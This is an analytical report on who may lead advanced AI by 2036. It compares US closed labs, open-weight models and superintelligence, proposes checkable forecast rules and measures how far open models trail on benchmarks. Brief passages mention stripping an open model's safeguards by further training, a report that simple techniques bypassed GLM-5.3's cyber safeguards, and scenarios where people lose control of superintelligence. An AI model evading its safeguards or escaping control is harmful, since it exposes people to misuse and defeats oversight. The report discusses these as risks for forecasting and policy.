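# Who will lead advanced AI by 2036: comparing dominance by US labs, spread through open-weight models, and superintelligence

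## The three scenarios and the terms they use

In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means large general-purpose models, which are programs that write, code, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build the best ones. Debates about where the field will stand in 2036 tend to focus on three futures: a few US companies keep their lead, freely downloadable models catch up and spread, or AI arrives that far exceeds human ability. These futures are not mutually exclusive, although commentators often treat them as if they were. Explaining how they can overlap requires a few definitions.

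A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training produces *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its developer's service, if at all.

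### The scenarios as their supporters put them

People who expect US labs to stay ahead usually start with hardware. Frontier training requires enormous numbers of advanced chips, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's AI chip-cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025, compared with 15 percent for China. The United States also attracts the most talented researchers. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, has argued that the best closed models keep opening up new and more valuable kinds of work, so open models are always catching up. A follower can match an earlier leading model and still have little to offer the customers who pay most, whose money funds the leaders' next round of chips.

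Supporters of the open-weight scenario answer that no lead lasts long enough to matter. They argue that once one lab has shown that something is possible, others reproduce it within months and publish the weights, and prices fall. One method that helps them is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparable coding. It also cited data from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads there. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists several groups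 with different motives for publishing weights, including big companies that profit when a complementary product gets cheaper, scientists who want something to study, and people who distrust any small group with this much power.

The key factor in the superintelligence scenario is AI's effect on AI research. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a group's work. At 2x, a team does in six months what would take it a year without AI. Supporters expect uplift to climb until some lab has a *superhuman AI researcher*, one the lab would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. AI would then run the research that produces better AI. *Takeoff* is the period in which this research takes AI from roughly human level to *superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many lab leaders believe that models will keep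 improving predictably with more data and computation. Segal writes that if they are right, superintelligence could be three to five years away, though other researchers are more sceptical.

### How a frontier model comes about

The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with random weights and a very large body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real one and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. This happens trillions of times. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text quadruples the computation.

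Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Muse Spark Open, the subject of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. If Meta had trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), training would have taken 6 × 42 billion × 20 trillion, or about 5 × 10²⁴, operations.

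A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially good at completing tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve this. They set tasks whose results a program or another model can score, such as solving a maths problem or fixing broken software that has tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like those that scored well more likely. Much of the computation at this stage goes into producing the attempts. Developers also train the model at this stage to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

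After training, the developer runs the model for users, which is called inference. Each output token takes roughly two operations per active weight, or about 84 billion operations for Muse Spark Open, and a long task can require millions of tokens. Models also tend to do better on hard problems when they reason at length, so more computation during inference can improve their performance.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available for training and running models. It depends mainly on advanced chips, and both uses draw on the same stock. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling one of the world's best models, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Chip supply is therefore a *driver*, a factor whose changes make a scenario more or less likely.

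### What a download allows

Someone who pays for a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers. The developer can see the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or its price, and close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines without sending data to its developer, train it further on that data, and pass on the result if the licence permits. When Amazon launched an open-weight model called Ergo, it said its customers had asked for this kind of control (Amazon, 2026). Publishing weights can also help the developer. For example, other companies could host Moonshot's Kimi K3 on chips that Moonshot did not have.

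Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can undo a model's built-in safeguards by training it a little further, at minimal cost. Companies therefore prepare open and closed models for release differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine have to apply for Mythos. That arrangement works only as long as Anthropic runs the model itself. An open-weight developer has to change what is in the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot did this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by cutting hacking data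 before releasing the weights.

Rebuilding a model from scratch takes its training data and code as well as its weights, so many people reserve the term "open source" for releases that include all three. Licences also limit what users can do with the weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses a licence that permits nearly anything, whereas Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires a separate agreement from companies with revenue above $20 million a month. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, Muse Spark Open takes up about 408 gigabytes, and Meta advertises it for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops. At the same compression, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which in practice means a server, so far fewer people can run it than can download it.

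### The field in December 2026

The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Which company ranks first depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Fable 5.2 in first place on December 3, with a score of 368 on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law, but rated it poor at software engineering. Meta's closed model, Muse Wonder, is close behind.

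Another measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. An 8-point gain is roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own office, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

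The best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, and the other main developers are Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with its GLM series, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek. Moonshot first sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed model on October 23, then published the weights on November 4. At launch it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), no model with published or promised weights had come so close to the top before. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

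US developers of open-weight models had a poor year until October, when Meta and the startup Reflection released new models. Without those releases, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, now leads the US open-weight models.

The *capability gap* is the difference in score, on one date, between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. In Raschka's figures, it was 31 points on December 3, when Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. For Kimi's level, the lag was 64 days.

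All of these comparisons cover only public models, but labs keep stronger ones private, sometimes for months. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model, whose abilities reached ordinary subscribers in June 2026 under the Fable name (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Raschka cautions that the lag figures have the same limitation, since a lab may have reached a given score privately well before it released anything. Open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest existing models than the public scores suggest, though outsiders cannot tell how much further.

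### Scenarios, forecasts and the three questions

A scenario is a connected account of how the future might go, with causes, a sequence of events and an end state. It doesn't need a probability. A short example is "US labs stay ahead because they have most of the chips." A forecast gives an outcome, a date and a probability, so that people can check it later. An example, with an invented number, is "There is a 70 percent chance that the model with the highest ECI score on December 31, 2035 comes from a US company."

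Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario requires three independent events, each with a 70 percent chance, its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, even though each event is likely on its own. Scenarios are useful for finding the drivers, the points at which events could turn out differently.

Whether a future would be welcome is a separate question from both, and opinions about it are not evidence of which future is coming. Xinhua calls the world of closed models an oligopoly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", in a post that Krywko quotes.

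The three scenarios are about different things: who leads, how widely ability has spread, and how capable AI has become. In December 2026, a US company has the best public model, a downloadable model is a few months behind it, and nobody has released a superintelligence. So the first scenario describes the present, the second describes a good part of it, and the third has not happened. If a US lab built superintelligence in 2034, AI would be far more capable and the US would still lead, but the ability might not spread, because the lab might keep the model private. If a Chinese company instead published the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, all three scenarios would have come true. None of them would have come true if a Chinese company took the lead with a closed model, open releases largely stopped, and superintelligence still seemed far off.

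A forecaster could therefore consistently give the three scenarios chances of 75, 50 and 35 percent, even though these add up to 160 percent. But the answers affect one another. Segal points out that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the leading powers could pull so far ahead that their followers can never catch up. A yes to the third question would then make a yes to the second less likely.

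## Defining outcomes that can be checked

Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that open models will have caught up by the mid-2030s. Ten years later, two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the prediction came true, because one counts downloads and the other compares test scores. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague". A forecaster can avoid this by fixing a date, choosing a measure of leadership, and defining the possible outcomes so that exactly one will come true.

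### Three published sets of futures

The most elaborate set of scenarios is *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI-run research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. In Plateau, models stop improving much and small, cheap ones spread. In Big AI, a handful of US companies take control of the market. In Take-off, AI runs its own development. The other two, Diplomacy and Arms Race, depend on whether governments cooperate. Each scenario has two endings. Plateau, for example, ends either with useful AI available to everyone or with a wave of cyberattacks after outsiders strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

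The Centre for Future Generations built its storylines by listing 25 factors, cutting them to nine, and turning each of those into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, a "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors. AI research counts as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Open-weight models count as powerful once someone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It decided not to give likelihoods.

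Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, has two scenarios. In one, US policymakers have tightened controls on chip exports and disrupted distillation by Chinese labs, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, policymakers have not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says the countries compete on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It calls capability the most important.

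OpenAI's set looks two years ahead. OpenAI's *The Prompt* (2025), the company's newsletter, lists it under the title "AI Global Scenario-Planning", and a blog post, *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, reproduces the text and adds a commentary from a Chinese perspective. There are four futures. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, describes the chart behind them, which has relative US computing capacity on one axis and US adoption and diffusion of AI on the other:

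| | US computing growth slows | US computing capacity pulls ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US leads in adoption** | The US Standard | America's AI Century |
| **China leads or gains in adoption** | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | China's AI+ World |

To see which future is developing, OpenAI suggests watching China's progress on compute, market share by country, and adoption inside the US and China, a list that does not include model capability.

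OpenAI did not attach probabilities either. In January 2026 it called the race "complex and challenging to forecast", according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026). The blog's commentator did assign probabilities, giving 40 percent to China's AI+ World and 25 percent to America's AI Century. Nobody could score those probabilities, because there is no rule for deciding which of the four futures the world is in.

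### Futures that fit nowhere

Anthropic's two scenarios don't cover every outcome. Neither would apply if US models were eight months ahead in 2028, or if a Chinese lab took the lead, which Anthropic warns about in its introduction. Each scenario also ties an outcome to a cause, but Chinese labs might keep up even if controls tighten. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that something like this has been happening, with the gap shrinking from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the US was adding controls. Definitions of outcomes should leave out causes, so that people who disagree about export policy can still agree on what happened.

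Anthropic's scenarios and OpenAI's chart also leave out slower progress. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 in both of its scenarios. OpenAI's chart has no axis for AI capability, even though OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* notes that some projections assume incremental progress and others sharp jumps. The Centre for Future Generations handles this much better because its Plateau and Take-off scenarios cover both ends of the range.

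Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines a separate outcome for open-weight models. These models appear throughout the Centre for Future Generations' storylines, but the team left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought the combination unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but assigning probabilities requires a set of outcomes that covers every possible future, including those without large-scale misuse.

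The think tank's threshold for a powerful model is also a problem because it is based on training compute, and developers can get similar results with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/170 of the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

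The Centre for Future Generations also defines a "narrow" US lead over China inconsistently. Its list of factors defines it as less than one year, but its explanation of which combinations it discarded defines it as at least one year. Where there was no international agreement, the team discarded every combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead. Under the definition in the list, a scenario with a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone meets both conditions, because there is a clear front-runner and the US is less than a year ahead of China. Read literally, the filter therefore removes the case in which China wins outright.

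Anthropic and OpenAI also assume that some country or company will control the best AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which expects people to lose control of superintelligence altogether. The Centre for Future Generations does have a similar ending, called Loss of Control.

### What the authors have at stake

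Anthropic sells access to closed models. The policies it recommends would reduce its Chinese competitors' supply of chips and stop them from distilling its models. It may well be right about those policies, but the future it describes as good is the one in which governments adopt them.

OpenAI needs data centres and power. In an October submission to the US government, OpenAI (2025) said the need to lead in AI was also a "once-in-a-century opportunity" to strengthen the economy, and gave its own estimate of what the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure would add. In the future it presents as best for the US, the country first solves its infrastructure bottlenecks.

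The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to act, though it has no models to sell. Several of its researchers worked with RAND Europe on Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which calls for a European preparedness plan. A think tank that wants government action has a reason to prefer futures with something for governments to prevent, and its decision to drop harmless open-weight models would be consistent with such a preference.

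### Two questions and six cells

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site Kritik Bakis, divides outcomes along two axes in a way that is close to usable. The first axis runs from superintelligence to "bounded and jagged" AI, which is impressive but uneven and eventually hits limits. The second is how easily followers can catch up, but that is hard to observe on a given day, so it is better to ask who is leading.

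That leaves two questions, both with a deadline of 31 December 2036:

- **Question A:** Does superintelligence exist?
- **Question B:** Who leads on that date or, if superintelligence appears earlier, on the day it appears?

Question B uses the day superintelligence arrives because the situation could change very quickly afterwards. The first holder might use it to extend its lead, or might lose control of it, so a measurement taken years later would not separate who got there first from what happened next.

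Two answers to A and three to B make six cells:

| | US labs with closed models | Open-weight models at or near parity | Another holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Superintelligence** | A US company has it and keeps the weights | Anyone can download a superintelligence, or a model very close to one | A Chinese lab or a government has it, or nobody controls it |
| **No superintelligence** | The best models are American and closed, as in 2026 | Anyone can download a model about as good as the best | For example, a Chinese company leads with a closed model |

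### Resolution rules

A resolution rule states in advance what evidence will settle a question. Question A needs one because people use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Amadori and colleagues mention both AI that surpasses the brightest people in every domain and AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The definition used here is closer to the first, which is less demanding, but "much better than the best humans" and "virtually all cognitive tasks" still need numerical thresholds.

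In one workable version, an independent panel picks 100 kinds of cognitive work before looking at any candidate system. The list must include work that is hard to score, such as negotiating, running a project for months, or deciding which research problem is worth pursuing. The answer to A is yes if a single system beats the best human specialists at 95 or more of the 100. Beating them means that expert judges, without knowing who produced the work, prefer the system's at least 90 percent of the time. A system could therefore pass despite negotiating badly, but not if it were weak across a whole family of skills.

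A lab might keep such a system private, so evidence that becomes public by 30 June 2037 should count if it shows that the system existed by the deadline. A company's announcement alone is not enough.

For Question B, the forecaster applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If no person or organisation can stop or modify the leading system, the answer is *another holder*.
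2. If the best open-weight model is ahead of the best closed model, or no more than 4 ECI points behind it, the answer is *open-weight models*, whichever country they come from.
3. If the best closed model belongs to a private company with its headquarters in the US, the answer is *US labs*.
4. In every other case, the answer is *another holder*.

The rules apply in order, so two answers can never both apply, and the last rule covers every remaining case, including a French lab or an international consortium. A company no longer counts as private if a government owns most of it or directs what it trains and who can use the result. A government safety check before release does not count as direction. The number of US companies near the top does not affect the answer, although the cost of frontier training will probably limit it to a few.

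If superintelligence has not appeared, the score gap should be averaged over the last day of each month from July to December 2036, because with a single reading one well-timed release could decide the outcome. Only models that outsiders can test should count, including those restricted to approved customers, as Anthropic's Mythos is. If superintelligence has appeared, the gap should be measured once, on the day it arrives, and the new system should count even if it is private. The drawback is that an open-weight release three months later would not change the result, so a forecaster who cares about how fast superintelligence would spread has to ask that separately.

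### Why 4 points

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. An 8-point threshold would make the current result borderline, whereas open-weight models would have to halve the recent gap to meet a 4-point threshold.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it roughly equated a gain of 5 points with a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. If that still holds, a model 8 points behind the leader can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader can, and a model 4 points behind can complete tasks a little over half as long. "Near parity" seems a fair description of a 4-point gap, though a threshold of 3 or 5 points would also be reasonable.

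A lag in months can understate how far open models trail closed ones, though it is easier to understand than a gap in points. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of only three months but a gap of about 7 points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so three months of steady progress would be worth only 3.5 points. The two measures can differ because closed labs may have released a much better model since they first reached the open model's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example on a different index. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. If parity were defined as a lag of no more than four months, GLM-5.2 would already have met the definition.

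ECI scores shift slightly as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks, and Epoch may revise the scale, which it currently sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A forecaster should therefore save a copy of the current version and define the threshold as one fifth of the gap between those two models' scores, so that it still applies if the units change. If the index no longer exists in 2036, or its benchmarks have become too easy for the models, the panel from Question A can compare the models on new tests.

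A more serious problem is that general scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. A model could meet the 4-point rule and still be well behind at very important work.

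Under these rules, the world would have been in the cell for US labs without superintelligence on 30 April 2026, based on a single reading instead of an average. In Epoch AI's data, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. The gap was 7.8 points, so rule 2 did not apply. Rule 3 applied because OpenAI is a private US company. Nobody had shown a superintelligence.

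Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for those scores are wide, from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The rule uses the central estimates because waiting for such ranges to stop overlapping could leave the question open forever. If the average gap in 2036 is 3.8 or 4.2 points, whoever reports the answer should also state how close it was.

### Mistakes the rules are meant to prevent

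The three scenarios can come true together. If a survey asks which is most likely, someone who expects a US lab to build superintelligence has two answers that match their view but can choose only one. Using the six cells avoids this problem because only one cell matches that forecast.

People who expect AI to level off, and who often find no category that fits their view, belong in the bottom row. So does what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the expectation that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. This row is broad. It includes both a world where progress stopped in 2029 and one where superintelligence was six months away at the deadline. A follow-up question can separate them: did the frontier gain less than 3 points a year in 2035 and 2036? At the recent pace, it would gain 14 points a year.

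Arguments about who is winning often change measures halfway through. The Asia Society essay says the capability gap has shrunk to two or three months, then adds that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, and its rankings reflect price as well as quality, so a cheap model can be very popular while far behind in capability. The essay itself credits the Chinese models' popularity partly to their low cost. The commentary on OpenAI's scenarios goes further, arguing that China need not win the frontier race because wide deployment is a different kind of leadership. That may be true, but it answers a different question from B. A forecast of deployment needs its own measure, such as a share of paid usage, applied consistently.

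"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories, though they are easy to confuse in 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI and Google have both published weights, for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Anthropic believes that Chinese labs are generally starting to keep their best models closed. If they did, and one of them overtook the US, the answer to Question B would be *another holder*. If Meta or Amazon published a model within 4 points of the best closed one, the answer would be *open-weight models*, even if every leading developer were American.

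## Measuring how far open-weight models trail

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models six weeks to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because people count the lag differently and use different tests.

### From scores to a lag

Measuring a lag requires a list of models with their release dates and their scores on a single scale. On a chart of score against time, the closed models that beat every earlier closed model form a staircase. The lag is the time between the open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model on that staircase with a score at least as high.

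Raschka used this method on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to get the 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is how long open-weight models took to catch up with Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. Nobody had published better weights by December 3, so the best downloadable model was then level with the best closed model of 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date because it only matched Claude Fable 5, from June.

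The best open-weight model becomes one day more dated each day until a better one is released. Suppose each new open-weight leader is two months behind at release and is replaced three months later. The lag then grows from two months to five before returning to two, and it averages three and a half months. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag on release days, and a measurement taken just after a big release will look better for open models than one taken just before.

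The lag also depends on which release date is used. It would fall from 64 days to 52 if measured to the day Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of the day it published the weights.

### How the ECI is built

The ECI, which the rule for Question B uses, relies on item response theory, a method from exam design. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

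1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one at 158 should score 83 percent, and one at 142 should score 17 percent. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. The method doesn't require every model to have a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to set each benchmark's weight by hand.

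A single score cannot show how a model's abilities vary between tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering, so it trails GPT-6 Astra overall but leads it on software engineering.

Whoever fits the index has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones, because the curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it and a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement affects the results. The choice will matter more as models get better at the existing tests.

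The "Bayesian" in that title refers to a change Epoch AI made in November. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Epoch can now say, for example, that GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But by then GPT-6 Astra stood at 169, three points above Lee's figure. Revisions of that size can change the answer to who leads when it depends on a 4-point difference.

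### Epoch AI's three months and four

Epoch AI published its first average lag on this scale in October 2025, covering January 2023 to October 2025. It drew one staircase for closed models and another for open-weight models, then measured the horizontal distance in time between them at each score. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though the headline gave it as 3. The average vertical distance, in score, was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

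The lag varied a lot within that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To judge significance, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of the refits.

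That rule is generous, since a model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level. Noisier scores also produce shorter lags under it. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. The October estimate made a similar allowance, counting DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4 at 125 points to 126. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the methods differed and the earlier figure had a wide interval.

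### How the tests change the answer

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it trailed closed models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. (Each result is a range because Kimi K3's score fell between those of two closed models.) The ECI score was preliminary, but much of the difference between the two results comes from what the indexes test. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was very good at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

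DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, shows the opposite pattern. yaroslavvb puts it 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to beat it were o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released only three and a half months earlier. So open models' lag shrank from almost ten months to about six weeks on the Artificial Analysis index, but grew from three and a half months to about five on Epoch's. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the version of the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used consists of 2026 tests that are very hard for older models, but any claim that the lag is shrinking should still specify the index.

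In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) got the date in the title by extending the trend on the main index until the lag reached zero, then repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

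Artificial Analysis also changes its index as models outgrow the tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine current tests and fourteen "legacy" ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Raschka used the Progress Index for this reason. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, deliberately change the tests. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks that mattered in each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents. These results are good evidence that developers are copying new kinds of model faster, but weaker evidence of how far open models trail the current frontier.

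### Practised tests

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on large numbers of similar tasks. The LessWrong analysis of open and closed models tried to measure the effect by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 crossings, the lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

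Practice probably explains a good part of the difference, but there may be other causes. People who run private tests often avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's own servers and use other hosting companies, which sometimes run the models slightly worse. According to the analysis, OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, which could make closed models look better on a "private" test. All three reasoning benchmarks were also private, so open models may trail on them because they are weaker at reasoning. It seems safer to read 8 to 10 months as the lag on those eight tests than as the true lag with the cheating taken out.

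The gap may be larger in everyday work than on either kind of test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the set of benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its models.

### Uneven skills

Cybersecurity has the best separate measurements, because governments and companies want to know how long they have before attackers can download a model with a new ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it.

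AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks and could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long task going. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

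AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. At list prices, a full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test that set the same dollar budget for each model might show a shorter lag, at least where extra attempts help.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity dates from October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on a version of the ECI made up of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already out in August, so its lag at release would be about two months shorter and closer to AISI's figures.

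Lag can also be measured for a single ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. That lag of about five months is more useful to someone defending a network than any average over general benchmarks.

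Open models also trail further in visual reasoning than they do on average. On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from photos, they were about seven months behind.

### Private models and training dates

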